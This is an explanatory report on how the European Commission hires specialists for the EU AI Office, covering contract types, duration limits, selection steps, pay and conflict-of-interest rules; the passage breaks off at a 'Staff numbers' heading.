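# Fixed-term contracts at the EU AI Office: how the European Commission hires AI specialists

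## The AI Office and the contracts it can offer

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that implements and enforces the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Its staff prepare guidance on the Act, help national authorities apply it consistently, and supervise companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Office has sole authority to enforce the Act for those models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission can evaluate a model, request information and measures from its provider, and apply sanctions, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Office is responsible for enforcement from August 2026.

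This work needs people who can test a large model, or who know EU product safety law in detail. Since 2024 the Commission has hired most of the Office's outside specialists on contracts that end after a few years. Its choice of contract is limited, partly because of the Office's place within the EU's administration.

The European Commission (2024) created the AI Office by its own decision, as part of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy (CNECT in vacancy references). The Office works under that department's annual management plan and follows the Commission's internal procedures. It is not an EU agency, which would be a separate body with its own section of the budget and its own posts. Agencies hire most of their temporary staff under Article 2(f) of the EU's staff rules, on contracts that can become permanent. The AI Office cannot use Article 2(f) because that article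 covers only agency posts.

Enforcement specialists mostly join two of the Office's six units, A.2 ("Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Compliance") and A.3 ("Artificial Intelligence Safety"), which together enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A.2 also coordinates implementing legislation and guidance, follows the work on technical standards and provides the secretariat of the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), a vacancy notice for a team leader in A.2, describes this division of work.

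### Officials, agents and seconded experts

An official is a permanent EU civil servant, whom an institution normally appoints after an open competition. Temporary agents and contract agents both work on contracts, but only temporary agents fill posts that appear in the budget. A seconded national expert remains the employee of a national administration or a similar body, which lends the expert to the EU. For instance, *Seconded National Expert* (2026), a call from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), offered a one-year secondment in Vienna to work on data and AI.

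Each EU institution and agency has an establishment plan, which is the list of its posts in the budget. The European Parliament and the Council, as the budgetary authorities, classify some of these posts as temporary. The rest are permanent posts, which the Commission intends for officials.

The governing law is a two-part regulation, EUR-Lex's *Staff Regulations of Officials and the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants* (1962), cited here in the consolidated text of 1 January 2026. The Staff Regulations govern officials, and the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants (CEOS) govern people whom the EU engages by contract. Article 1 of the CEOS does not list seconded national experts, because their contract is with their home employer.

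### Temporary agents

Article 2 of the CEOS defines six types of temporary agent. Two of them do not apply to the AI Office. Point (c) covers the personal staff of office-holders and political groups, and point (e) covers national diplomats on loan to the EU's foreign service.

Under Article 2(a), an institution hires someone for a post that the budgetary authorities have classified as temporary. Under Article 2(b), it hires someone to fill a permanent post for a limited time. Article 2(d) also covers permanent posts filled for a limited time, but these are paid from research and investment funds, which is why a notice may offer "2(b)/2(d)" as a pair. Article 2(f) covers temporary posts, like 2(a), but the post must be in an agency's establishment plan.

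Under Article 8, an institution may engage a 2(a) agent, and an agency a 2(f) agent, for a fixed or an indefinite period. If the first contract is for a fixed period, the employer may renew it once for another fixed period, and any further renewal must be indefinite. According to its *Vacancies* page, Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation in criminal justice, usually gives temporary agents a first contract of five years and follows the same renewal rules.

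The law is much stricter for 2(b) and 2(d) contracts. The first contract can last at most four years. The institution may renew it once, for up to two years, and only if the first contract provided for renewal. After that, the person can no longer serve as a temporary agent under these provisions, and can take up an established post only by becoming an official.

On the text of the CEOS alone, a 2(a) contract looks like the better offer for a specialist the AI Office wants to keep. But the European Commission's *Commission Decision on policies for the engagement and use of temporary agents* (2013) has largely ruled out using it that way, because it limits 2(a) contracts in the Commission's departments to four years, with one extension of at most two years. A contract on those terms ends before the second renewal, which would have had to be indefinite. The decision allows exceptions to this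 maximum.

The 2013 decision also restricts when a department may use 2(b) at all. Because permanent posts are for officials, 2(b) agents may make up no more than 3% of the Commission's authorised permanent posts. The department must first have published the post to officials without success. In addition, one of three conditions must hold:

- The reserve lists, which name people who have passed a competition, do not exist or are too short.
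- The department needs a specialist, has no temporary post available, and could not justify a competition for so few posts.
- The staffing need is itself temporary.

The same rules apply to 2(d).

The length of the contract depends on which condition the department invokes. For a specialist post, the first contract can run for up to four years and the extension for up to two, which is the full statutory allowance. If reserve lists are missing, the first contract generally runs for up to three years, and the department has to organise a selection procedure before going beyond that. The team leader notice of 2025 offered one to three years and a single extension of up to two, for a maximum of five years, one less than a specialist post allows. Its terms on grading also follow the rule for missing reserve lists. The job called for long experience of product safety law and AI policy, and most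 people would call that a specialist post, but the Commission appears to have used the rule for missing reserve lists.

### Contract agents

There are two types of contract agent, and the AI Office again cannot use the more secure type to hire AI specialists. Article 3a of the CEOS allows an institution such as the Commission to hire contract agents only for manual work and administrative support. Its other uses are limited to agencies, the EU's delegations and representations, and certain other entities. A 3a contract may last up to five years and be renewed once for a fixed period of up to five more. Any later renewal is indefinite, but an agent in the highest function group, FG IV, must first show an ability to work in a third EU language. DG CONNECT could hire a clerk for some support tasks under Article 3a, but not someone to evaluate models.

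The remaining option is Article 3b, which covers "contract staff for auxiliary tasks". Despite the name, a 3b agent may do almost any work in function groups (FG) II to IV except manual and administrative support, and FG IV includes advisory and technical tasks of the kind that AI specialists perform. A 3b agent may also stand in for an absent colleague, though only exceptionally for an administrator in a highly specialised post and never for a head of unit.

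Under Article 80, officials or temporary agents supervise contract agents in every function group. A 3b agent can therefore advise, draft and test, but is poorly placed to run a team. Consistent with this rule, the Commission advertised the job of A.2 team leader, who supervises lawyers and technical experts, as a temporary agent post.

A 3b contract is always for a fixed period and can never become indefinite. The institution can renew it any number of times, but under Article 88 the person's actual employment there may not exceed six years. The shortest engagement is three months, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)431* (2024).

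| Contract | Who may use it | Post in the establishment plan? | Maximum length | Renewals | Can it become indefinite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary agent 2(a) | EU institutions, including the Commission | Yes, a temporary post | None in the CEOS; normally 4 + 2 years in the Commission | One for a fixed period, then indefinite; in the Commission, normally one extension only | Yes under the CEOS; normally no in the Commission |
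| Temporary agent 2(b) | EU institutions, including the Commission | Yes, a permanent post | 4 + 2 years | One, of up to 2 years | No |
| Temporary agent 2(d) | EU institutions with posts on research and investment funds | Yes, a permanent post | 4 + 2 years | One, of up to 2 years | No |
| Temporary agent 2(f) | EU agencies only | Yes, a temporary post at the agency | None overall | One for a fixed period, then indefinite | Yes, at the second renewal |
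| Contract agent 3a | Agencies, delegations, representations and some other entities; institutions only for manual and support tasks | No | 5 + 5 years while fixed-term | One for a fixed period, then indefinite | Yes, at the second renewal |
| Contract agent 3b | EU institutions, including the Commission | No | 6 years in one institution | No set number within the 6 years | No |

### The seven-year rule

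A 2004 Commission decision, C(2004)1597/6, limits the total time that non-permanent staff may work in its departments to seven years. A specialist therefore cannot spend six years as a 3b agent and another six as a 2(b) agent, although the CEOS do not rule this out. The *Decision on the non-application of the Commission Decision on the maximum duration* (2019) of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) confirms the seven-year limit. EFSA opted out of the rule on the ground that its own staff, nearly all of them on 2(f) or 3a contracts, fall outside it. Since April 2019, time as a seconded national expert no longer counts towards the seven years, according to the same document.

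*The anti cumulation rule* (2019), a set of training slides from the staff union U4U, explains how the limit works. It is seven years within any period of twelve, counted back from the end of the proposed new contract. Time under 2(a), 2(b), 2(d) and 3b contracts all counts. So does work for the Commission under a private service contract, even through a company, which a technical consultant might not expect. Time at other EU institutions or the executive agencies does not count. The Commission counts in days, at 220 to the year, and the total must stay below 1,540.

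A shorter contract does not always help, because the window moves with the contract. U4U gives the example of a candidate who had two three-year contracts at the Commission, then spent two years at the European Parliament and two in the private sector. A new three-year contract would bring the total to eight years, because one year of the oldest contract would fall outside the window. A two-year contract would also bring the total to eight, because that earlier year would still count.

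Someone who has served the full six years as a 3b agent has less than one further year left. Before starting a three-year 2(b) contract, that person would have to spend more than five years away from the Commission. The new contract would take up three of the seven years, so fewer than four years of the old service could fall within the nine years before it begins.

The Commission can make exceptions to the seven-year rule in the interest of the service, but these cannot override the statutory limits in Articles 8 and 88. An exception could therefore allow a full 2(b) contract after six years under 3b, but not a seventh year under 3b itself. In an undated appeal, U4U asks for a reform that would let staff combine up to six years as contract agents with up to six as temporary agents, in either order. The Commission could relax its own seven-year rule without new legislation, but changing the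 six-year limit would need the Parliament and the Council. An occasion for reform may be near, since the Commission is due to present a large-scale administrative review by the end of 2026, according to Encompass' *Reforming the European Commission's civil service as a case of institutional adaptation*.

### Posts and money

In practice, the AI Office chooses between 3b and 2(b)/2(d) contracts. Its vacancy notices offer 3b contracts more often, partly because of the establishment plan.

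Under Article 79 of the CEOS, institutions pay contract agents, including 3b agents, from a general appropriation for that purpose. They give the budgetary authorities yearly forecasts of how many contract agents they expect to use in each function group, but they don't have to create a post for each one. The CEOS also set no percentage limit on 3b staff like the 3% limit that the Commission applies to 2(b) staff. A department with a new task and a sufficient budget can therefore add 3b agents without waiting for the establishment plan to grow.

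Hiring under 2(b) is slower. Article 9 allows an institution to engage temporary agents only to fill vacant posts in the plan, and under 2(b) the post must be one that an official could have filled. Officials of the Commission and the other institutions, and people who have passed a competition, have priority, so an outside expert may apply and lose the post to an official. According to the team leader notice, the Commission would turn to a temporary agent only if none of the priority candidates best fitted the job.

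When a 2(b) agent's contract ends, the permanent post stays in the establishment plan, and the Commission can appoint an official to it, possibly the same person if they have passed a competition by then. A 3b agent leaves no post to fill, but the department can hire a successor if it still has the money. It cannot keep the agent who has learned the job past six years, because that limit applies to each agent, not to the work.

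## The calls since 2024 and how candidates are selected

The Commission began hiring for the AI Office in March 2024, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act. It first wanted technology specialists and administrative assistants. By July 2026 it was looking mainly for people to investigate companies and run enforcement cases. Most of these jobs were for contract agents.

| Deadline | Jobs | Contract | Posts or hires |
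|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2024 | Technology specialists; administrative assistants | Contract agent | 27 technology specialists hired, counting a July 2024 round |
| 25 July 2024 | Technology specialists, legal officers, policy specialists | Secondment of national experts | 20 posts |
| 15 January 2025 | Legal officers; policy officers | Contract agent 3b, FG IV | No number given |
| 2 June 2025 | Team leader, unit A.2 | Temporary agent 2(b)/2(d) | 1 |
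| 15 September 2025 | Administrative agent, unit A.3 | Contract agent 3b, FG II | 1 |
| 17 August 2026 | Legal officer, unit A.2 | Contract agent 3b, FG IV | 1 |
| 17 August 2026 | Administrative assistant, unit A.2 | Contract agent 3b, FG III | 1 |
| 8 September 2026 | Technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists, paralegals | Contract agent 3b, FG IV (paralegals FG III) | About 40 expected over 2027 |

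### The calls of 2024 and 2025

The first two calls opened on 7 March 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). The University of Groningen's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office* (2024) lists the deadline as 27 March, less than three weeks later. Research scientists, software and data engineers and hardware specialists could apply as technology specialists. They needed a master's degree in a relevant field and at least one year of technical experience, according to *The AI Office is hiring*, a page on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's site artificialintelligenceact.eu. Experience of evaluating models, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), was an advantage but not required.

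The Commission planned interviews from late spring to autumn 2024, and Euronews (2024) reported that the first recruits might start work that autumn. On 12 December, more than eight months after the deadline, the Commission was still recruiting from the March calls, according to its *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024).

The Commission hired 27 technology specialists through two rounds, in March and July 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The July round is harder to trace than the March one, and the Commission did not mention it in its December announcement. The Commission did issue a call for seconded national experts with a deadline of 25 July 2024. It offered six posts for technology specialists, seven for legal officers and seven for policy specialists, each for one year with a possible extension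 to four (European Commission, 2024). If Transformer counted this call as the July round, up to six of the 27 may be seconded national experts rather than contract agents.

The December announcement opened two more calls, for legal officers and policy officers. Both offered renewable one-year contracts in FG IV. Recruits could join any of five units, including those for robotics and for "AI for Societal Good", so not all of them would work on the AI Act. Applicants needed at least three years' experience, in EU digital legislation for the legal jobs and in EU digital policy for the policy jobs. The Commission hoped to interview in early 2025 and have recruits start from the spring. It did not say how many jobs there were, and a commentator in the European Business Review complained about this the following week.

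Around the same time, the Commission was looking for a lead scientific adviser to guide its approach to general-purpose models. Applications closed in December 2024. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported that the job was still vacant in May 2025 despite dozens of applications. Transformer found that it was still unfilled in autumn 2025.

Two notices from 2025 each advertised one job. The European Commission wanted a lawyer for the A.2 team leader post, with at least five years' experience after qualifying, four of them leading or coordinating a team. The team leader would supervise work on the technical requirements for high-risk AI systems and on products that other EU safety laws also cover. The European Commission (2025) also sought an administrative agent for the AI Safety unit, A.3, to manage the head of unit's calendar and correspondence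 and to file enforcement documents.

### The enforcement call of July 2026

The Commission's July 2026 call was for the Office's enforcement team. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that DG CONNECT will have about 40 openings for contract agents over 2027, mainly in units A.2 and A.3. That is a large number for an office that, by Transformer's count, had just over 125 staff in autumn 2025.

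The openings depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The EU had not agreed either budget when the call opened. The long-term budget matters because a one-year contract that starts during 2027 will run into 2028, and any renewal will fall entirely in the new budget period. The Commission reserves the right to postpone, reduce or stop the recruitment.

Candidates choose one of four profiles, and the Commission has not said how it will divide the 40 openings among them:

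- Technology specialists (FG IV) build and run evaluations of general-purpose models, investigate possible infringements alongside lawyers, and monitor the market and new risks.
- Legal officers (FG IV) work on the same investigations and contribute to secondary legislation, guidelines and codes of practice.
- Operations specialists (FG IV) keep track of the Office's dealings with each AI provider, sort incoming messages, prepare briefings and flag missed deadlines.
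- Paralegals (FG III) do legal research, manage case files and help to organise evidence.

The Commission divides the technology profile into ten sub-profiles. A candidate can fit one or several of them, or bring another useful mix of technical and scientific skills.

| Sub-profile | Expertise sought |
|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | Large language models, AI agents, large-scale training, computer vision |
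| AI software engineering | Complex AI systems and the tools for running them; strong general engineers with a demonstrable interest in AI also qualify |
| Sociotechnical research | Experiments, surveys and analyses of AI's risks and benefits for society |
| AI security | Protecting model weights, security audits and red-teaming, AI-enabled cyber threats |
| AI safety | Model evaluations, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), alignment, jailbreaks and other attacks, risk management |
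| Technical project management | Completing complex AI projects with teams from several disciplines |
| Audit and compliance | Checking AI systems and models against legal requirements and planning remedies |
| Risk areas | Loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber; harmful manipulation; other risks to the public |
| AI infrastructure | AI chips, data centre infrastructure for training and running models, the hardware supply chain |
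| Foresight and quantitative analysis | Forecasting, scenarios, trends in AI capabilities and adoption, economics and game theory |

The range of backgrounds is wider than in March 2024, when the Commission described the job in terms of computer science, engineering and hardware. Social scientists who run surveys on deployed AI systems now have a sub-profile to apply under, as do economists who model how companies respond to regulation. A biosecurity expert could apply under risk areas but would also need a good understanding of AI.

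The requirements for lawyers have also changed. In December 2024 the Commission wanted lawyers who could draft guidelines and other documents while it prepared to implement the Act. In 2026 it asks for hands-on experience of compliance monitoring, audits or investigations, gained either at a public authority or by advising or representing regulated companies.

DG CONNECT also advertised two single jobs in A.2 in July 2026, with an earlier deadline of 17 August. One was for a legal officer and had almost the same requirements as the enforcement call (European Commission, 2026), so a lawyer could apply for that job and also join the pool for 2027. The other was for an administrative assistant, who might help with recruitment by preparing calls, screening applications and following up with candidates (European Commission, 2026).

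### Who can apply

An FG IV contract agent normally needs a diploma for at least three years of university study. The recruiting department can accept equivalent professional training if the interest of the service justifies it, according to the *Call for Expression of Interest for Contract Staff* (2026) from EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office. A degree from outside the EU counts only if a member state recognises it as equivalent, which affects EU citizens who studied in Britain or the United States.

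The Commission adds requirements for each job. In the 2026 enforcement call, legal officers need two years of relevant experience with a master's degree in law, or three years with a bachelor's. Paralegals need a relevant post-secondary diploma and two years' experience. For technology specialists, the Commission sets no degree subject or minimum years of experience. An engineer with a bachelor's degree, whom the March 2024 rules excluded, could therefore apply in 2026.

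In the AI Office's notices, the Commission asks for thorough knowledge of one official EU language (level C1 on the European scale) and satisfactory knowledge of a second (B2). But to register with EPSO as a contract agent, a candidate must have English, French or German as the second language. An applicant who gives English as the first language therefore needs French or German at B2.

Candidates must also be citizens of an EU member state. The Commission can authorise exceptions under Article 12 of the CEOS for temporary agents and Article 82 for contract agents. It is unclear whether the AI Office has ever used one. Its 2025 and 2026 notices list citizenship as a condition without mentioning exceptions, so a non-EU specialist reading them would have little reason to apply.

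Nationality can also matter among EU citizens, though it is not a formal criterion. In its single-job notices of July 2026, the Commission encourages applications from 14 countries with too few nationals on its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. It reserves no jobs for their citizens and says it recruits strictly on merit.

### From registration to offer

A contract agent candidate has to sign up in two places. One is EPSO's CAST (Contract Agents Selection Tool) database, which is open all year to candidates for any EU institution. The candidate creates an account, chooses a profile and function group, and enters their education and experience. EPSO has no AI profile, so an AI safety researcher would probably choose information and communication technology, though IT security or project management might also fit. EPSO excludes candidates for a year if they apply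 twice for the same function group in the same profile.

Candidates must also tell DG CONNECT that they are interested in the AI Office. For the single jobs, they had to email a CV and an application form to the unit. For the enforcement call, they had to complete an online form by noon on 8 September 2026. DG CONNECT selects only people in the CAST database, so candidates must register with EPSO as well as apply to DG CONNECT.

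Forms submitted under the enforcement call go into a pool. Each time a job becomes vacant, DG CONNECT searches the pool for the "best matches". A candidate may hear within weeks of an opening, or may wait through all of 2027 without hearing anything.

EPSO requires waiting candidates to confirm their interest at least every six months. Recruiters cannot see the details of anyone who misses the date, and the candidate may not notice. A person who registered in early September 2026, for example, has to renew by early March 2027. A candidate can restore a lapsed CAST registration at any time by renewing it. The Commission keeps the forms of unsuccessful candidates for ten years, but an old form is of little use while the registration is lapsed.

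Next come EPSO's tests, which a candidate cannot take in advance. EPSO invites only people whom a recruiting department has shortlisted. The tests are multiple choice, in the candidate's first language, and have three parts:

- verbal reasoning, with 20 questions in 35 minutes and a pass mark of 10;
- numerical reasoning, with 10 questions in 20 minutes;
- abstract reasoning, with 10 questions in 10 minutes, and a pass mark of 10 out of 20 for the numerical and abstract parts together.

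The tests don't measure knowledge of AI or law. EPSO explains in its answers to candidates that recruiters see only whether someone passed, so a high score gives no advantage. A pass is valid for ten years, for the same function group and any lower one, across all profiles. Someone who passed at FG IV for another EU job within that period can skip this stage.

For everyone else, the test calendar adds to the wait. EPSO's *Contract staff selection procedures always open for registration* lists sittings on 17 June, 22 July, 6 October and 19 November 2026, with results roughly four to six weeks after each. Someone shortlisted by a unit in mid-October would sit the tests on 19 November and get the result at the end of December. The Commission's wording does not rule out an interview before the tests, which could save some time, but the Commission cannot recruit anyone who has not passed them.

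A candidate who fails must wait four months before EPSO can invite them again at the same level or higher, and a department must first shortlist them again. EPSO does not automatically offer another date to candidates who miss the test. Invitations normally arrive in the candidate's EPSO account about two weeks before the test, and EPSO expects candidates to check the account every three days. EPSO does not tell candidates which department is interested, so a specialist who applied to the AI Office months earlier may not know whether the invitation resulted from that application.

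The recruiting department is responsible for interviews. EPSO writes in its 2026 call that candidates who pass the tests will go on to an interview or further tests, but in its answers to candidates it says only that they "may be invited". At the AI Office, a selection panel interviews candidates in English and possibly in a second official language. A department may add a written test, a practical exercise or a simulation, and it can invite several people for one job. For its single vacancies, DG CONNECT contacts only the applicants it wants to interview.

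The candidate the panel chooses must provide diplomas and other evidence, and pass a medical check. Conflict-of-interest rules also apply to the enforcement jobs, which could matter to applicants from companies that the Office supervises. The Commission states in the enforcement call that neither an invitation to the tests nor an interview commits it to offering a job. Candidates who pass everything but receive no offer keep their test result, and other departments can invite them to interview.

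### The procedure for temporary agents

For the 2025 team leader post, applicants emailed a CV and a form to unit A.2, and a panel used those documents to choose whom to interview. The selection did not use the CAST database or the reasoning tests. The second language could be any official EU language, although the job also required very good English. Applicants competed for one specific post rather than a place in a pool for possible openings.

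Outside candidates for this post were at a disadvantage because Article 29 of the Staff Regulations gives priority to officials and laureates (people who have passed an open competition). The Commission had also advertised the post to its own staff and the other EU institutions, and had told laureates about it.

This priority matters more for some jobs than others. Many officials have drafted EU legislation or worked on product safety, so an outside lawyer could reasonably expect strong internal candidates for the team leader post. Far fewer officials are likely to have tested a large AI model for dangerous capabilities, so an outside expert in that field would probably face less competition from them. But the Commission has advertised model evaluation jobs to outsiders mainly as contract agent posts, for which its notices give officials and laureates no priority.

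## Pay, renewal and what follows the contract

Contract and temporary agents earn a basic monthly salary based on their grade and their step within it. Staff normally move up one step every two years. The EU adds allowances for people who move to another country or have a family, then deducts social contributions and its own tax.

The European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (2025) gives the latest official pay amounts, which took effect on 1 July 2025. The FG IV scale runs up to grade 18, but recruits normally start in grade 13, 14 or 16.

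| Contract | Grade | Basic salary, step 1 | Basic salary, top step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract agent, FG IV | 13 | €4,449.31 | €5,034.18 |
| Contract agent, FG IV | 14 | €5,034.18 | €5,695.87 |
| Contract agent, FG IV | 16 | €6,444.59 | €7,291.72 |
| Temporary agent | AD5 | €6,152.64 | €6,961.29 |
| Temporary agent | AD6 | €6,961.29 | €7,876.27 |
| Temporary agent | AD7 | €7,876.27 | €8,911.48 |
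| Temporary agent | AD8 | €8,911.48 | €10,082.77 |

These figures are about to change. In July the staff union Union Syndicale (2026) predicted a pay rise of more than 3% for 2026, backdated to 1 July. The new amounts usually appear on payslips around mid-December, according to Union Syndicale's *2025 Annual update*. A 3% rise would add about €151 to the grade 14 starting salary. But the employee's pension contribution also rose in July, from 13.1% to 14.1% of basic salary, which would offset about a third of that gain.

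### How experience sets the starting grade

A contract agent's starting grade depends on years of experience. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) lists the agency's thresholds for FG IV as grade 13 for less than five years, grade 14 for five to 17 years, and grade 16 for 17 years or more. The Commission has its own grading rules, so its thresholds may differ. On the agency's scale, someone with 16 years of experience starts on the same salary as someone with five, and even a specialist with 20 years would start about €517 a month below a temporary agent at AD6.

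The Commission has more discretion over the grades of temporary agents. In its 2025 team leader notice, it ties the grade to that of a recent or planned competition in the field. If there is none, the grade starts at AD5. The Commission may offer AD6 or AD7 after considering the candidate's experience, the level of responsibility and the labour market for that profile. It reserves AD8 for "very exceptional circumstances". A candidate with the required five years' legal experience could still have been offered AD5.

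### A worked example

This example compares pay in two posts for a technology specialist from Portugal who moves to Brussels in January 2027. The specialist has six years' experience, is single and has no children. Under the European Defence Agency's thresholds, they would enter grade 14 as a 3b agent. The other post is a hypothetical Commission offer as a temporary agent at AD6. Both calculations use step 1, the July 2025 salaries and the July 2026 pension rate.

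| Monthly amount | 3b agent, grade 14 | Temporary agent, AD6 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic salary | €5,034 | €6,961 |
| Expatriation allowance (16%) | + €805 | + €1,114 |
| **Gross pay** | **€5,840** | **€8,075** |
| Pension contribution (14.1%) | − €710 | − €982 |
| Health and accident insurance (1.8%) | − €91 | − €125 |
| Unemployment insurance | − €30 | − €42 |
| EU tax (estimate) | − €313 | − €526 |
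| Solidarity levy (estimate) | − €8 | − €92 |
| **Net pay (estimate)** | **about €4,690** | **about €6,310** |

Rounding explains differences of a euro or two. The unemployment contribution is 0.81% of basic salary above a fixed allowance of €1,289.66 for contract agents and €1,719.56 for temporary agents.

Belgium does not tax these salaries. The EU's own tax has bands from 8% to 45%. It applies to basic salary after contributions and a further 10% deduction for expenses, but not to the expatriation allowance. The 3b agent pays €831 in contributions, so the taxable amount is (5,034 − 831) × 0.9, or about €3,783. The first €154 is tax-free. The agent then pays 8% on the next €2,562, 10% on the next €1,025 and 12.5% on the last €42, for a total of €313. This estimate multiplies the bands in the EU's 1968 tax regulation by the 2025 coefficient of 7.8037. The solidarity levy is 6% of whatever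 basic salary remains above €3,754.

The temporary agent takes home about €1,620 more each month than the 3b contract agent. If the 2025 notice's terms applied, the temporary agent's contract could last at most five years, compared with six for the 3b contract. The temporary agent would still earn more in total, about €379,000 net over five years compared with about €338,000 over six, before any pay rises.

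Eligibility for the expatriation allowance is worth checking early. The allowance generally goes to people who are not Belgian citizens and did not live or work in Belgium during the five years ending six months before they start. A Spanish engineer who has worked for a Brussels company since 2023 would probably not qualify, and on the 3b contract would receive €805 a month less than someone who does.

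Staff with families also receive a household allowance of €241.21 a month plus 2% of basic salary, and a child allowance of €527.06 a month for each dependent child. With one child, the 3b agent's gross pay would rise by about €1,008 a month: €342 for the household, €527 for the child, and €139 because the expatriation allowance is a percentage of a total that includes both. *Remuneration* (2025), a pay summary from Fusion for Energy, an EU body that works on fusion power, also lists €128.76 a month for a child below school age and an education allowance of up to €357.62, which can double in some cases.

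The length of the first contract affects how much money an agent gets for moving. Under Article 24 of the CEOS, someone expected to serve one to two years receives a third of the full installation allowance, and someone expected to serve three years or more receives all of it. The full amount for a single person is one month's basic salary. The 3b agent would get about €1,678 on a one-year contract, while an AD6 agent with a three-year contract would get €6,961. Both could also claim removal costs, for which the contract must last at least 12 months.

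### From January 2027 to January 2033

Suppose the specialist starts as a 3b agent on 16 January 2027. The European Parliament approved the EU's 2027 budget in late November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026), so one of the two budget decisions that the enforcement call depended on has been made. The Commission must still decide how many AI Office jobs to fund from that budget.

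The first nine months are probation, which in this case ends on 15 October 2027. A long illness or maternity leave can extend probation to at most 15 months. At least one month before it ends, the agent's superiors must report on the agent's ability, efficiency and conduct, and the agent then has eight working days to comment. If the Commission dismisses the agent, it owes a third of a month's basic salary for each month completed, or about €15,100 after the full nine months.

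An agent who passes has only three months left, because the first contract ends on 15 January 2028. In the enforcement call, the European Commission offers "the possibility of extensions up to 6 years in total" but doesn't fix the length of each extension. The agent might receive one long extension or have to wait for a decision every year. The contract could run until 15 January 2033 at the latest. Pay would grow slowly in the meantime, with steps of about €105 a month in January 2029 and €107 a month in January 2031.

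Either side can also end the contract early if it contains a notice clause. The notice period is at least one month per year of service, with a maximum of three months, or six if the contract has been renewed. If the Commission ends the contract, it must pay the employee a third of their basic salary for the rest of the term.

Under the 2025 team leader notice, a temporary agent who started on the same day would also have nine months' probation. The first contract would end between January 2028 and January 2030 and could be extended once, until January 2032 at the latest. With a three-year first contract, the only renewal decision would come in the third year, which makes it easier to sign a lease or move a family.

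When the contract ends, a former agent without a new job may qualify for an EU unemployment allowance. The allowance is normally between €1,418.63 and €2,837.22 a month for contract agents, and between €1,891.50 and €3,783.03 for temporary agents. Six years' service is usually too short for an EU retirement pension, because the Staff Regulations require ten, but the agent can transfer the value of the pension rights to another scheme.

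### Ways to stay in the EU institutions

An agent can enter an open competition at any time, and passing one is the most direct way to become an official. The general competitions are crowded, with about 170,000 people applying for 1,500 entry-level jobs at the EU institutions in 2026, or about 113 per job, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«المفوضية الأوروبية».. جهة مرموقة بحوافز مالية وضغوط عمل خاصة* (2026). A competition for AI specialists would probably attract far fewer applicants.

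Internal competitions are open only to people who already work for the institution. Under Article 82 of the CEOS, a contract agent needs three years' service in the institution before entering one, so the specialist in the example could not compete before January 2030. FG IV agents can compete for administrator posts at AD5 and AD6, or for assistant posts at AST1 to AST4. The law limits contract agents to 5% of the year's appointments to the function groups concerned. The specialist also depends on the Commission holding a suitable competition before January 2033, which it has no duty to do. The CEOS set no minimum service for temporary agents, although the notice for a particular competition may.

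The specialist could also move to a 2(b) temporary agent post at the Commission, but the seven-year rule means that a late move would leave little time there. If they moved in January 2030, the new contract could last just under four years.

An EU agency can offer a 2(f) contract, which can become permanent, but the specialist would have to pass the agency's own selection procedure. Agencies normally hire outside candidates at AD5 to AD8, and can go up to AD12 in justified cases. Most agencies are outside Brussels, and the EU adjusts salaries to local living costs. At the July 2025 rates, an AD6 basic salary of €6,961 becomes about €7,428 at the Agency for Fundamental Rights in Vienna and €6,056 at the EU's cybersecurity agency in Athens.

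### Conflicts of interest and later jobs

Many AI specialists will come from, or later want to join, companies that the AI Office supervises. The Staff Regulations cover both situations, and the CEOS apply the same rules to temporary and contract agents.

Before hiring anyone, the Commission must check for conflicts of interest, and candidates must declare actual and potential ones on a form. While employed, agents may not handle a matter in which they have a personal, family or financial interest that could impair their independence. They also may not keep or acquire a stake in a supervised company if it is large enough to impair their independence. The law doesn't say how large that is, so an engineer who owns shares in an AI developer cannot tell from the text alone whether they must sell them. Agents must also report a spouse's job.

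Staff need permission for outside work, even if it is unpaid. Researchers who want to publish about the EU's work must first tell the Commission, which has 30 working days to object if publication would seriously harm the EU's interests.

For two years after leaving, former agents must inform the Commission before they take up any new job, paid or unpaid. If the job relates to their work during the last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions. If the Commission does not reply within 30 working days, the job counts as approved. Former agents are not automatically barred from joining an AI company, but someone who had just evaluated that company's models can expect close scrutiny. A separate 12-month restriction on lobbying former colleagues covers only senior officials.

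Former agents also may not disclose confidential information from their work. If they make an invention related to the EU's work within a year of leaving, the law presumes that it belongs to the EU unless they prove otherwise.

### What to find out before accepting

Because the grade determines most of the pay, an applicant should first ask which years of experience the Commission has counted, and should get the grade and step in writing before resigning from another job. At the July 2025 rates, basic salary is about €585 a month lower in grade 13 than in grade 14, and an expatriate in grade 13 would lose a further 16% of that difference.

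Candidates may also want to ask the unit how long its extensions usually last, when it tells people about them, and whether it has money for the job after 2027, though it may not know about the money until the EU agrees its next long-term budget. Anyone who has worked for the Commission before should ask how much of that time counts towards the six-year and seven-year limits. Anyone who hopes to stay permanently should ask whether the Commission plans an internal competition in their field after they complete three years.

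Before signing, applicants from AI companies should tell the Commission about any shares, stock options or right to return to their old employer. If the Commission decides that a conflict of interest is serious, it can keep them off work involving the company concerned, which could rule out much of the work a model evaluator was hired to do.

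## Whether fixed-term posts attract and keep AI expertise

The AI Office has grown every year since 2024, though more slowly than the Commission planned. It has hired some researchers whom companies also want, but it has left two senior posts empty for long periods. It is harder to tell how much its contracts contributed to these results, because the public evidence is mostly headcounts and the opinions of people who follow the Office.

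### Staff numbers

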